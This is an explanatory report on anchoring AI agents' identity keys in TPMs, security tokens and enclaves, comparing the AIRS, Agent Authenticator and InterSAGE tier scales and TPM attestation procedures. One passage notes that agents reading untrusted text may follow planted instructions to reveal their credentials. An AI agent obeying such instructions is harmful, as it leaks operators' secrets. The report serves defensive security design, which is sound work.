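# Hardware and software trust anchors for AI agent identity keys, and how services set a minimum tier

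## What does it mean to anchor an AI agent's identity key?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, with little human supervision. It might read a code repository and push a change to it, or compare prices and place an order. Much of this happens on services that other people run, and each service has to decide whether an agent is the same one it dealt with before. One solution is to give the agent a cryptographic key, called an agent identity key, and have it sign something with that key on each visit. A signature alone proves little, so it matters whether the key is anchored, meaning that evidence the service can check connects the key to something the service already trusts, such as a chip maker's root certificate.

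### What a signature proves

A key pair consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. Signing a message takes the private key; checking the signature takes only the public one. In RSA, a long-established signature scheme, the arithmetic fits on paper if the numbers are tiny. Let an agent's public key be the pair 33 and 3, which it has registered with a service, and let its private key be 7. When the agent connects, three things happen:

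1. The service picks a random number, say 4, and sends it as a challenge.
2. The agent raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder is 16, and the agent sends back 16.
3. The service raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the number it sent, so it accepts the signature.

With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 times 11. Real RSA keys replace the 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, too large to factor by any published method, and real protocols scramble and pad the message before signing it. The service has to send a new challenge each time, because an eavesdropper who recorded the 16 could replay it if the service sent a 4 again.

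Suppose the 7 is stored in a file, and a thief has copied the file. The thief's computer would also answer 16, as would a security chip with the same number locked inside it. A correct answer shows that somebody able to use the private key responded to this challenge, but not where the key is or how many copies exist. Repeating the challenge doesn't help, because any copy of the key can answer correctly every time. A service that wants to know either of these needs other evidence about the key.

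### Certificates, attestation and the party that checks

That evidence usually starts with a certificate, which is a signed statement about somebody's public key. A chip maker might sign one stating that a certain public key belongs to a chip it built. The service checks the signature with the maker's own public key, so it needs a reason to trust that key too. Often the reason is another certificate, signed with a more senior key at the same company. The chain ends at a root certificate, which its owner signed with its own key and which the service accepted in advance, typically by putting it on a list. This root is the trust anchor, and the service trusts it because it has decided to believe the organisation behind it, not because of any mathematical proof.

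Attestation uses such a chain to back a claim about where a key is or what software is running. Suppose a security chip generates the agent's key pair internally. The chip also holds a second key, which it uses only to sign statements about its own contents, and a certificate chain links this second key to the maker's root. The chip uses the second key to sign a statement that includes the agent's public key and the rule that the private key must stay inside the chip. When the agent answers a challenge with its private key, a service that trusts the maker can tell that the key is in a genuine chip. Similarly, to attest to software, the hardware records a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the program does) of each program as it loads, and signs the record. Both kinds of attestation depend on trusting the maker, because the signatures would still verify if the maker had designed the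 chip badly or lost control of its root key.

The standard vocabulary for this comes from the RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), which distinguishes three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence against a policy and issues a result. The relying party uses the result to decide what to do, as when a bank's system refuses to transact with a machine that is not known to be in a good state. People who work on logins and digital credentials often call the relying party "the verifier", so the longer name "attestation verifier" is clearer for the role that appraises evidence.

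A service may check the hardware evidence itself or delegate the check to an identity provider or a registrar, an organisation that enrols agents and vouches for what it found. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design proposal by an independent researcher, favours delegation so that services don't have to understand every vendor's attestation format. The verifier would reduce the evidence to a level, and the service would write its rules in terms of levels. This is convenient, but the service must then trust the verifier's judgement about which chip makers to believe.

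### Bearer secrets, and why agents make them worse

Many agents today sign nothing. They present a bearer secret, such as an API key, which works for whoever holds it. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside tools. Of these, 88% require credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, the usual standard for issuing limited and expiring access. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that bearer tokens and static API keys "do not prove identity". They add that people often leave such secrets unprotected in configuration files and logs.

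An agent with an API key has to send the key with every request, so the key can leak from any network, tool or log file it passes through. An agent with a signing key sends only a signature, which is valid for one challenge. The service stores only the public key, so someone who breaks into the service doesn't get the private key needed to sign.

In practice, services often combine the two arrangements. After verifying a signature, a service commonly issues an access token so the agent doesn't have to log in again at every step. If this is a plain bearer token, anyone who copies it can use it. A sender-constrained token avoids this problem because it works only with a fresh signature from a named key. NIST recommends one such mechanism, DPoP (for "proof of possession"), as a defence against many kinds of token theft. These measures don't protect a private key stored in an ordinary file, which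 malware can copy as easily as an API key. Hardware is supposed to prevent that copying.

Programs have kept secrets in files for decades, but Ganesan identifies three things that change with agents. Agents read untrusted text for their work, such as bug reports and the documentation of other people's code, and the model may follow instructions in it, including an instruction to reveal its credentials. Agents also start subprocesses, which their own safeguards do not observe, and they act at machine speed, with nobody checking each step. Only the untrusted text is really new, since ordinary build scripts also start subprocesses and run unattended. It puts any secret the agent can access within reach of anyone who can get the agent to read something, and thieves have already harvested credentials this way.

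Passkeys protect people well against credential theft. They are key pairs, one per website, often kept in secure hardware. Agents can't use them as they stand because every use requires a human gesture. Ganesan proposes to give agents similar benefits by keeping their keys in a separate program that the model cannot read. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, so the case for the proposal rests on argument.

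### Where the key can live

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security component that creates keys and signs with them without releasing them. It may be a separate chip or firmware in the processor. A virtual TPM (vTPM) is software that offers the same commands to a virtual machine. The cloud operator or the hypervisor, the layer that runs virtual machines, supplies it. A security token is a small removable device that holds a key, often a USB stick or a smart card. It is different from an access token, which is a string of text.

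An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. Some enclaves only hold keys and sign with them, as Apple's Secure Enclave does for ordinary apps, while designs such as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX also isolate the code that uses the keys. A cloud key service keeps the key in the operator's systems and signs on request. The agent needs another credential to make that request, which raises the same question of where to store it. The last option is an ordinary file, which any program with permission to read it can copy. A service cannot tell from the signatures alone which of these six places holds the key.

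### Four questions inside "hardware-backed"

The term "hardware-backed" fits most of these places to store a key, but it blurs four separate questions: whether anyone can copy the key, whether its holder can cheaply make another, whether the service knows what software is using it, and who is responsible for the agent. An agent on an office computer, for example, may have its identity key stored in a genuine TPM, with attestation to prove it.

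The attestation is most useful for ruling out copies of the key. Unless the chip has a flaw, the private key exists in one place. But the hardware binds the key to the machine, so twenty instances on that office computer could all sign with the one key while the service sees a single agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products for agents, argues that agents particularly need hardware binding because anyone who has a model's weights can run many instances of it at once. The survey overstates what the hardware does when it argues that nobody can enforce that an instance is unique without such binding.

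A TPM's attestation does not limit how many keys an operator can have. The same TPM can generate many keys, each as hard to copy as the first. A service that wants one account per machine has to count machines instead of keys, and check whether each machine has a physical TPM or a virtual one that an operator can create in software.

A TPM will ordinarily sign for any program that has permission to use the key, which could be the agent or malware running under the same account. Signed records of what the computer loaded can narrow down which software could be signing, but they don't establish how the agent will behave, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. Otsuka and colleagues write that a credential that verifies what an agent is "cannot guarantee what it will *do*". They make the same point about workload identity, the credentials that cloud systems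 issue to a running process after checking its properties.

Hardware helps least with establishing who is responsible for an agent. The chip maker's certificate identifies a chip, and the maker may not know who bought it. An agent is not a legal person, so a person or an organisation has to be responsible for it, and a contract, a registration or a signed delegation has to establish that link. For this purpose, a key in a plain file that a known company has registered under its own name is better than an anonymous key in even the best chip. But according to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. NIST warns that sharing credentials creates "accountability gaps", especially in finance and health, where parties need to prove afterwards who did what.

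### What NIST has said so far

NIST's 2026 statements are the closest thing to official guidance in the United States, and on key protection they are mostly questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. They also asked whether agent identities should be "tied to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries", and how to enforce this. Spruce Systems (2026), a digital identity company, replied that identities should be tied to all three, so that actions can be attributed and organisations held accountable. Spruce does not separate the four questions. Only the organisational tie identifies whom to hold accountable. The hardware tie helps indirectly,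 by making it less likely that somebody else signed.

The August blog post, which drew on the public comments, mentions hardware once. In it, NIST reports that many people believe cloud deployments will offer better security services that can use hardware roots of trust, but agents on local machines will persist. It recommends a hardened environment or a sandbox for local agents. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines advise agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens. A second post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

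The practical work has yet to appear. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, Galluzzo (2026) said the concept paper had received over 600 formal responses and still described the demonstration project as planned. In April, Otsuka and colleagues had rated the paper as sound in direction but without guidance that anyone could implement. The project's scope is the larger limitation. Booth and colleagues confined the initial effort to agents inside enterprises and left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The project as they framed it will not help services open to strangers' agents, which have the most reason to ask where a key is stored. The scales for grading agents' keys have come mostly from individual authors instead.

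## Which tiers have been proposed, and what does each scale measure?

Three proposals from 2026 grade how well an agent's identity key is protected. *Agent Identity Registry System* (AIRS; Drake, 2026) describes a global registry of agents with five tiers. Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, which keeps keys in a separate program the model cannot read, has four assurance levels, AL0 to AL3. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols for trust between agents, part of which sorts key storage into three tiers. The table describes revision 05 of AIRS, dated 27 October.

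| | AIRS | Agent Authenticator | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sovereign: physical TPM, as a separate chip or firmware. Portable: smart card or security token | AL3: enclave that also isolates the agent's code and measures the software running it | Tier 3: enclave |
| Middle | Enclave: key in a hardware enclave. Virtual: vTPM or another key that a cloud operator protects | AL2: dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM, on a machine that does not isolate its other software. AL1: keystore without hardware isolation, or a cloud workload identity alone | Tier 2: operating-system keychain |
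| Bottom | Declared: software key | AL0: software key | Tier 1: file that only one account may read |
| What the order ranks | Cost of obtaining another identity | Isolation of the key and of the code that uses it | Difficulty of copying the key |
| Standing | Individual draft; its author runs a beta version | Single-author preprint; no full implementation | Six-author preprint; implementation details to follow |

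All three scales have a plain software key at the bottom. AIRS has a physical TPM at the top, while the other two have an enclave.

### Why the tops differ

Drake orders the tiers by physical scarcity, meaning that each additional identity requires another physical device. A TPM has a long-lived Endorsement Key certified by its maker, and the AIRS registry would accept each such key for only one identity. For smart cards and tokens, it would count serial numbers. An enclave or a vTPM may protect a key just as well, but its holder or the cloud operator can often create another key cheaply. Drake places both in the middle because the registry cannot determine whether two keys come from one device or two.

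The five names therefore form only three ranks. An agent may attach several keys to one identity, such as a laptop's TPM and a spare token, but only if they have the same rank. Each login includes the tier of the key that signed it, so the same agent can be sovereign at one login and portable at the next. An agent that moves from a software key to a TPM has to disable the software key permanently, because anyone who had copied the old key could otherwise use it to take over the upgraded identity.

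AIRS orders its tiers by scarcity, so a higher tier is not always better evidence that a key can't be copied. On some platforms, a registrar cannot check an enclave remotely. Drake's draft allows registrars to accept an enclave key on these platforms based on what the agent's own software reports, but notes that a software key could produce the same exchange. The draft therefore forbids services to treat the enclave tier alone as proof that a key resists copying. A service that needs such proof has to find out what evidence the registrar checked, because the token carries only the tier's name.

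Ganesan's order reflects a different worry, that malware on the same machine could get a TPM to sign for it. On a laptop, the Agent Authenticator would try to prevent this by signing only for programs it had launched. Ganesan concedes that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat this check, since most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program asked for a signature. At AL3, the processor isolates the agent's code as well as the key. The key becomes available only if a measurement of the software matches an expected value, so an attacker who has altered the cloud image doesn't get the key.

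This is an advantage over a TPM in a laptop, although a model in a correctly measured environment can still follow malicious instructions on a web page. AL3 also doesn't limit the number of agents, because an operator can rent another confidential machine and create another key. Ganesan instead makes agents accountable by having a named person approve each credential.

Zou and colleagues put enclaves at the top for a simpler reason, which is that the key never leaves the hardware. Their two examples, Intel's SGX and Amazon's Nitro, can also isolate code, but that isn't part of their stated reason. By the same reasoning a TPM belongs in the top tier too, yet the scale omits TPMs, security tokens and vTPMs. Zou and colleagues also don't explain how a service would learn an agent's tier. Their access rules can set a minimum "identity assurance level" but don't connect it to the three kinds of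 key storage. As it stands, the scale is guidance for whoever deploys an agent, and a service could not enforce it.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an early individual draft, defines "trust tiers" that rank agents by the checks a platform made at registration, such as whether the registrant controls a domain name. It rates behaviour with a separate score from 0 to 1. The tiers do not grade keys, so an agent could pass the checks with its key in a plain file.

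### Three machines on the three scales

An agent on a laptop with a physical TPM is sovereign in AIRS if the maker's certificate is valid and nobody has registered the chip before. On Ganesan's scale it typically reaches AL2. InterSAGE does not list this setup, and the nearest match is tier 2, whose keychains Zou and colleagues describe as hardware-backed. However, a TPM also fits their description of tier 3, a key that never leaves the hardware.

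A confidential cloud machine is a virtual machine whose memory the processor shields from the cloud operator. It qualifies as AL3 and as InterSAGE's tier 3 if the agent and its key are both inside the shielded part and the software matches its expected measurement. In AIRS it reaches only the middle rank. It counts as enclave if the evidence comes from the processor's maker, and as virtual if the key is in a vTPM that the cloud operator supplies.

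The last machine is a plain cloud machine with a vTPM and no such shielding. AIRS has a "virtual" tier for this case, but the other two scales don't mention vTPMs. On Ganesan's scale, AL1 seems the best fit because a vTPM is not dedicated hardware, but AL2 lists "TPM 2.0", so a careless verifier could accept a virtual one there. In InterSAGE, the machine is tier 2 at most. If the agent keeps its key in a file instead of using the vTPM, it gets the lowest tier on all three scales.

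AIRS therefore ranks the laptop above the confidential machine, while Ganesan ranks them the other way round. AIRS also gives the two cloud machines the same rank, although one keeps its key from the operator and the other may not. All of these placements are defensible. A forum worried about one party opening ten thousand accounts has reason to prefer the laptop, while a service worried about tampering with the agent's software has reason to prefer the confidential machine.

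A rule such as "top tier only" therefore has different effects on different scales. On Ganesan's scale, it would exclude ordinary laptops. In AIRS, it would exclude both cloud machines unless their operator gave each agent a physical token to sign with.

### Can a key in a file stay inside its boundary?

Zou and colleagues state that the private key never leaves its trust boundary in any of the three tiers. In their design, a trusted program, which they call the kernel, holds the key and signs on request, while the agent's own code has only a reference to the key. In an enclave, hardware enforces this separation. In the file tier, the only barrier they name is a permission setting that lets one account read and write the file and blocks other ordinary accounts.

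How well this works depends on which account the kernel runs under. If the kernel shares an account with the agent, any subprocess the agent starts can read the file and send the key elsewhere. Ganesan reports a similar theft in 2025, when malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines, where any local process could read the tokens and keys on disk. An owner-only permission does not stop this kind of theft, because a package's install script normally runs under the developer's account.

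Giving the kernel its own account would keep out ordinary malware, but not an administrator or somebody with a copy of the machine's unencrypted disk. At the file tier, then, a service can't rely on the statement, because it only describes how well-behaved software would handle the key. The security analysis in *InterSAGE* doesn't help here, because Zou and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot extract the key from the kernel.

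The weakness affects the log of everything the agent does as well as logins, because the same key signs that log. Zou and colleagues argue that a valid signature in the log proves that the named agent performed the action, and that anyone denying this must claim that somebody compromised the kernel. They accept that the key's tier would matter in such a dispute. If the key were stored in a file, the denial would be fairly easy to believe, because a thief could have copied the key without compromising the kernel.

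### How AIRS changed during 2026

The current AIRS draft is careful about what each tier proves, but earlier drafts were not. In the abstract of revision 01, from April, Drake described the anchor as a physical component whose key "cannot be extracted, cloned, or transferred", and listed vTPMs among such components. Drake also claimed there that "creating N identities requires N distinct physical devices".

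Neither claim holds for vTPMs. A cloud operator can create a thousand of them on hardware it already owns, and their keys are only as safe as the operator's systems. Drake acknowledged at least part of this in the same revision, where the tier table rated vTPMs "Not Sybil-resistant against hypervisor operator", so the abstract's claims went further than the table supported. (A Sybil attack is one party posing as many.) The claim about transfer was also wrong for security tokens, which their owners can hand to somebody else.

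Revisions 02 and 03 kept these claims. In revision 03, dated 23 May, Drake added a sensible warning that services should not infer good conduct from a tier, because a tier is "a starting signal, not a verdict". A new agent with a TPM has no track record, and one with a software key and years of good behaviour deserves more trust. Drake left the counting claim unchanged, and the paragraph containing the warning begins by repeating that many identities need proportionally many devices.

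By revision 05, Drake had separated scarcity from resistance to copying, noting that a mechanism can provide resistance to copying without providing scarcity. Drake now claims scarcity only for the sovereign and portable tiers. The five tiers kept their names and order, but the column beside them, which used to grade "Sybil resistance" from highest to lowest, now describes key protection and scarcity separately.

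Drake also makes weaker claims about the top tiers in the revised draft, which now says that whoever holds a device can sign with its key. A TPM can also replace its Endorsement Key, and the new key would count as a new anchor if the maker certified it. Drake therefore says that AIRS relies on identities being costly and accountable, "not on a fixed ratio of identities to devices".

These edits change which tiers a service can accept as proof of one device per agent. A service that relied on the April abstract might have accepted any hardware tier, and a single cloud operator could then have registered large numbers of vTPM identities with it. Under revision 05, the service has to accept only the sovereign and portable tiers.

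### Who has built what

None of the three proposals is a standard. AIRS is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the publisher of many of the internet's technical standards. No working group has adopted it, and it will expire on 30 April 2027 unless Drake renews it. Its intended status changed from Standards Track in April to Experimental by May.

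AIRS is nevertheless the only one of the three with an implementation to examine. Drake runs a registrar, 1id.com, which is in beta and has tried enrolment at all five tiers. Drake also runs the two services listed as accepting its tokens, both in alpha. MailPal.com, an email service for agents, sets rate limits by tier, and the chat platform geek.au displays each agent's tier as a badge. The draft gives no usage figures. It also lists no service run by anyone else, so there is no evidence yet that an independent service finds the tiers worth checking.

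The running code also lags behind the text. Revision 05 has a new procedure for proving that a key is inside a certified TPM, but the registrar still uses an older one, and Drake has measured the new procedure only in a proof of concept on four TPMs. On Apple devices, the registrar accepts enclave keys without attestation, so an agent can get the enclave label with no better evidence than a software key would provide. The authority that is supposed to decide which chip makers to trust does not exist yet.

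Ganesan's levels are at an earlier stage. They have not been fully implemented, so there is no worked example of a verifier deriving a level from a chip maker's or cloud operator's evidence. Ganesan plans to build versions on Linux with a TPM, on macOS with Apple's Secure Enclave and in a confidential cloud environment, which would test AL2 and AL3. Zou and colleagues call *InterSAGE* a positioning paper and leave formal proofs, performance tests and implementation details to later publications.

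## How does a physical TPM or security token prove that it holds a key?

AIRS ranks a key in a physical TPM highest, and Ganesan's scale ranks it second highest. A service can use either ranking only if someone can tell whether a key is in a chip or in a file. The key's own signatures look the same in both cases, so the proof depends on a second key in the same chip, one that the chip's maker has certified.

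### The seed and the keys that come from it

TPMs follow the *TPM 2.0 Library*, a specification that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, last updated in March 2026. Each TPM holds a secret random number, the endorsement primary seed, which never leaves it. To get a key from the seed, software sends the command TPM2_CreatePrimary with a template that sets the key's type, its size and the rules for its use. The TPM then calculates a key pair from the seed and the template. The same seed and template always give the same key pair, while changing any field of the template gives an unrelated one.

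Software can therefore erase a key after each use and have the TPM create it again later. This helps because TPMs have little memory. Most can load only three to seven objects at once, according to *Hardware Attestation for Email Sender Verification* (Drake, 2026), an April companion draft to AIRS.

An Endorsement Key (EK) is a key that a TPM derives from a template standardised by the Trusted Computing Group. The TPM's maker signs a certificate for the EK's public half and usually stores the certificate in the TPM, though some makers publish theirs online instead. One TPM can have several EKs, because each standard template gives a different key. In 2018 the Trusted Computing Group added a "high-range" set of templates for RSA and several elliptic curves (used in a newer kind of public-key scheme with shorter keys), according to its *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024).

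An EK from the default templates can decrypt but cannot sign. strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0*, the documentation for a VPN program, shows an Intel TPM whose stored key works only for encryption. To sign, the agent needs a second key, the Attestation Key (AK), which the TPM creates from the same seed with a different template. In AIRS, the AK is the agent identity key. The maker's certificate covers only the EK, so somebody has to establish that both keys are in the same TPM.

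### Separate chips and firmware

A discrete TPM is a separate microcontroller, usually on the motherboard, with its own bootloader and firmware. It exchanges commands with the main processor over a bus, whose wires an attacker can reach by opening the machine. A firmware TPM, such as Intel's PTT or AMD's fTPM, is a program that runs on a security controller built into the processor or its chipset. It has no separate bus to tap, but it shares its silicon with other functions.

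Discrete and firmware TPMs accept the same commands and produce the same kind of evidence. The main difference for the attestation verifier is that it has to trust a certificate from a chip maker such as Infineon for a discrete TPM, and from Intel or AMD for a firmware one.

### What the attributes promise

Every TPM key has a public area, a record that contains the public key and the rules the template set for it. Some of these rules are yes-or-no attributes, and four of them matter most for an AK:

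- fixedTPM means that the key can never move to another TPM, even in encrypted form.
- fixedParent means that the key has to stay under the parent it was created under, which may be another key or a seed. This alone would be too weak, because a key could still move along with its parent.
- sensitiveDataOrigin means that the TPM generated the private key itself. Without it, somebody could have made the key in a file, kept a copy and then imported it.
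- restricted means that the key signs only data the TPM has produced or hashed itself. The TPM checks that data from outside does not imitate one of its own statements, so software can't use the AK to sign a forged attestation.

For a decryption key such as the EK, "restricted" instead means that the TPM uses the decrypted data internally and releases it to the caller only under conditions that the specification defines.

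An AK cannot prove its own attributes. Suppose an agent sends a public area that lists all four, signed with the matching private key. The signature would verify even if the agent had made the key in software. For example, the owner of the earlier toy RSA key, with the 7 in a text file, could write "fixedTPM" next to the 33 and sign the result. The attributes are only the agent's claim until evidence from the EK confirms them, which is why Drake rules out the AK's signature as proof.

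### Credential activation

The EK can't sign a statement about the AK, so the usual proof relies on decryption. The verifier encrypts a secret that only the certified TPM can recover, and only while the AK is loaded in it. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) outlines this exchange, which runs as follows:

1. The agent's computer sends the verifier the EK certificate and the AK's public area. Neither is secret.
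2. The verifier follows the certificate to a maker's root that it trusts, and reads the AK's attributes. It now knows that a TPM with this EK exists, but has only the agent's word that the AK is inside.
3. The verifier picks a random secret and encrypts it with TPM2_MakeCredential. Recovering the secret takes the EK's private half and also the AK's Name, which is a hash of its public area. The verifier can do this step in ordinary software, since it needs only public keys. So far nobody else knows the secret.
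4. The computer loads both keys into the TPM and passes on the encrypted secret with TPM2_ActivateCredential. The TPM decrypts it using the EK and the Name of the AK that is loaded. If the AK differs from the one in step 1, even in a single attribute, the Names don't match and the command fails. Otherwise the TPM gives the secret to the computer.
5. The computer sends the secret back. If it is correct, the verifier issues a certificate for the AK.

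The computer now has the secret, which has no further use, but neither private key has left the TPM. The verifier now knows that the TPM with this EK holds an AK with this Name. It can also trust the AK's attributes, because the Name covers them and a sound TPM doesn't load a private key as fixedTPM unless it created that key itself. *How To Bind A TPM's Attestation Keys With Its Endorsement Key* (2023) points out that the link also lets the authority identify which AK to revoke if somebody compromises the EK.

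The exchange doesn't show where the TPM is. The agent's computer could forward every command to a TPM in another building and return the answers. The Trusted Computing Group treats matching a TPM to a particular device as a separate problem, which a further certificate from the computer's maker can solve. Drake's April draft acknowledges that, for email, the evidence similarly shows that hardware is present but not where the message was composed.

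### A second way to use the EK

In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group disclosed a flaw in its reference code, which makers can use as a basis for their TPMs. An affected TPM can complete credential activation for an AK even if it holds only the public half, so the private half could be in a file. A firmware update fixes the flaw. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG Trusted Platform Module Library v184* (2026), a repaired TPM may also accept challenges with a new label, which lets the verifier confirm that the TPM has the fix.

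Updates take time to reach every machine, so the Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) advises verifiers to switch to a different exchange in the meantime. The verifier creates a temporary HMAC key and encrypts it to the EK. (An HMAC is a checksum that only someone with the shared secret key can compute.) The TPM imports this key and uses it to authenticate a statement containing the AK's Name. The computer passes the statement to the verifier but can't forge one, because it never has the unencrypted HMAC key.

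This method, import-and-certify, needs no more messages than credential activation, and the statement also includes the TPM's firmware version. The method is vulnerable to the flaw unless the verifier checks that the statement's two names for the AK differ. They are identical when the TPM holds only the AK's public half.

### Authenticated creation in AIRS

In both of these exchanges the agent supplies an AK and the verifier checks it. Revision 05 of AIRS has a procedure, authenticated creation, in which the registrar writes the command that creates the AK. It begins once the registrar has validated the EK certificate:

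1. The registrar picks a random number, the salt, and encrypts it to the public key in the certificate. It sends this to the agent with a second random number in the clear.
2. The agent's software uses both to open a session in the TPM. The TPM decrypts the salt, keeps it, and returns a random number of its own. The registrar and the TPM each compute a session key from the salt and the two other numbers. The agent's software has seen those two but not the salt, so it cannot compute the key.
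3. The registrar writes a TPM2_CreatePrimary command with the standard EK template and a fresh challenge, and adds an HMAC made with the session key. The agent's software passes the command on unchanged. The TPM creates the key and returns its public area and a record of its creation, with another HMAC. The registrar checks all of this, and stops unless the public key is the one in the certificate.
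4. The registrar sends a second command, this time with the fixed template for the AK. It checks the response in the same way and takes the agent's public key from it. It doesn't accept a copy of the key from anywhere else.

Credential activation shows that a suitable AK is in a certified TPM. Authenticated creation also shows that the TPM created the AK from the registrar's template in response to this challenge. The agent cannot influence the template, so each seed can produce only one AK.

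More usefully, step 3 keeps a registrar from enrolling the same TPM several times. A maker may have certified several EKs in one TPM, and credential activation works with any of them, so a registrar that relied on it alone could count the same TPM more than once. Requiring an RSA certificate wouldn't prevent this, because two templates can both produce RSA keys of the same size. In step 3, the registrar has the TPM recreate the standard EK, which is the same key whichever certificate the owner offers. A registry that counts devices needs this step, but a service that only checks whether a key is in hardware doesn't.

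The procedure takes three exchanges with the registrar, compared with one for credential activation. It also works only if the TPM's endorsement keys have no password, which is the default. The session could authorise other commands that affect those keys, so Drake requires the agent's software to refuse anything except the two creation commands.

Drake has tried the new procedure, authenticated creation, on four TPMs, but Drake's registrar has not implemented it yet. The registrar still enrols TPMs with an import-and-certify proof, and uses credential activation when an agent adds a TPM to an existing identity. PC TPMs must support every command in the new procedure, which is a reason to expect it to work widely, but four TPMs are too few to confirm that.

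The Trusted Computing Group's August guidance describes a second flaw, which makes the choice of RSA a weakness. The time a TPM takes to decrypt can reveal what a verifier encrypted to an RSA key. On an affected TPM, this would expose the salt, and the agent's software could then forge the responses for a key stored in a file. The Trusted Computing Group recommends moving to elliptic-curve EKs, but AIRS revision 05, published two months later, accepts only RSA-2048. A time limit would help in the meantime, but Drake's procedure doesn't set one. The attack needs about one decryption per bit, so if each decryption takes 100 milliseconds, a 100-second limit would stop the attack before it recovers half of the 2,048 bits.

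### Fingerprints, and which command changes the seed

After the proof, the registrar must be able to recognise the TPM if it appears again. AIRS identifies it by an anchor fingerprint, the SHA-256 hash of the EK's public key in a standard encoding. A hash of the certificate would be less reliable, because a manufacturer can reissue the certificate for the same key, for instance to extend its expiry date. The hash would then change, and the registrar would mistake a known TPM for a new one.

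The registry permanently keeps each fingerprint with the AK from its original enrolment, and rejects any enrolment that pairs the fingerprint with a different AK. An owner who reinstalls the operating system can still enrol, because the fixed template produces the same AK again. A fingerprint also identifies a machine across services, so Drake's draft keeps fingerprints out of public lookups. In the enclave, virtual and declared tiers, the fingerprint is a hash of the agent's own key, so it identifies that key rather than a device.

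All of this assumes that the endorsement seed stays the same, and Drake's drafts differ on which command changes it. In the April email draft, Drake wrote that TPM2_Clear, the usual command for resetting a TPM, re-randomises the seed, so the AK changes and the agent has to enrol again. AIRS revision 05 names TPM2_ChangeEPS instead.

Revision 05 is right. In the command code that the Trusted Computing Group (2014) published with its specification, TPM2_ChangeEPS replaces the endorsement seed with a new random value. TPM2_Clear removes what belongs to the TPM's owner, according to *Package tss*, the documentation of a Java library for TPMs. Owner keys come from a separate seed. The April draft was also inconsistent. It said the EK certificate would still identify the hardware after a reset, but if the seed had changed, the TPM would derive a different EK, and the old certificate wouldn't match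 it.

After an ordinary reset, an agent can therefore still recreate both its EK and its AK. TPM2_ChangeEPS permanently destroys both, and the TPM can't enrol in the sovereign tier again unless its maker certifies the new EK. This should rarely happen by accident because, according to the tpm2-tools manual page *tpm2_changeeps*, the command needs platform authorisation, which the computer's boot firmware normally controls. Many TPMs may not offer the command at all. In *Relating tpm2_createprimary, Primary Seeds, and tpm2_clear*, a thread on a developers' mailing list, John S (2020) found no sign of it on one machine and quoted another developer who had never seen it on a production TPM.

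### Security tokens

AIRS's portable tier uses tokens that follow PIV, a US government standard for smart cards. YubiKeys, which are small USB tokens, also support PIV. A PIV token stores keys in numbered slots. The maker also installs an attestation key, which can sign, so the proof needs no encrypted secret. The token uses the attestation key to sign a certificate for the key in a slot, stating that the token generated the key and that nobody can export it. A chain of certificates links this certificate to the maker's root.

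An AIRS registrar checks every signature in the certificate chain, then sends a fresh challenge for the slot's key to sign. The challenge is necessary because a certificate isn't secret, so anyone with a copy could present it. The same token may also hold passkeys, which have their own attestation procedure.

The token's serial number is its anchor. The registrar has to read it from the signed attestation, since the agent could make up a number it sent separately. The attestation key would not work as an anchor because a manufacturer may use the same one in many tokens. For a YubiKey, the registrar hashes a string such as "piv:yubico:26877085" to get the fingerprint. Attestations for keys in other slots of the same token contain the same serial number, so extra slots don't give an agent extra identities.

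This arrangement depends on the maker never reusing a serial number and on the registrar knowing where in the certificate to find it. The list of accepted makers has to record that location for each maker, and registrars must reject tokens from any maker whose entry omits it.

Unlike a TPM's key, the key in a token's slot comes from random numbers, so it can't be regenerated from a template if the owner overwrites it. AIRS would then reject the token because its known serial number would be paired with a new key, and the token could never serve as an anchor again.

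### Who has to be trusted

The agent's operator doesn't have to be trusted about where the key is, which is the main achievement of these proofs. The verifier relies on other parties instead:

- The maker of the TPM or token has to protect its root key, certify only keys that are in real hardware, and build hardware that enforces the attributes.
- Whoever wrote the firmware has to have made no serious mistakes, and this can include the Trusted Computing Group, because a flaw in its reference code can affect several makers at once. The Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025) states that users could previously only assume that a TPM was working correctly, with no cryptographic proof of the firmware version. Newer TPMs can provide such proof.
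- The computer's maker often has to deliver the updates that repair a TPM.
- Whoever keeps the list of accepted roots has to choose well. If the list included the root for a cloud operator's vTPMs, software TPMs could pass as physical ones.
- A registrar, if the service uses one, has to have done the checks. Drake warns that a dishonest registrar could label a software key as hardware and invent a fingerprint for it, and that the registry's search for duplicates would not catch this.

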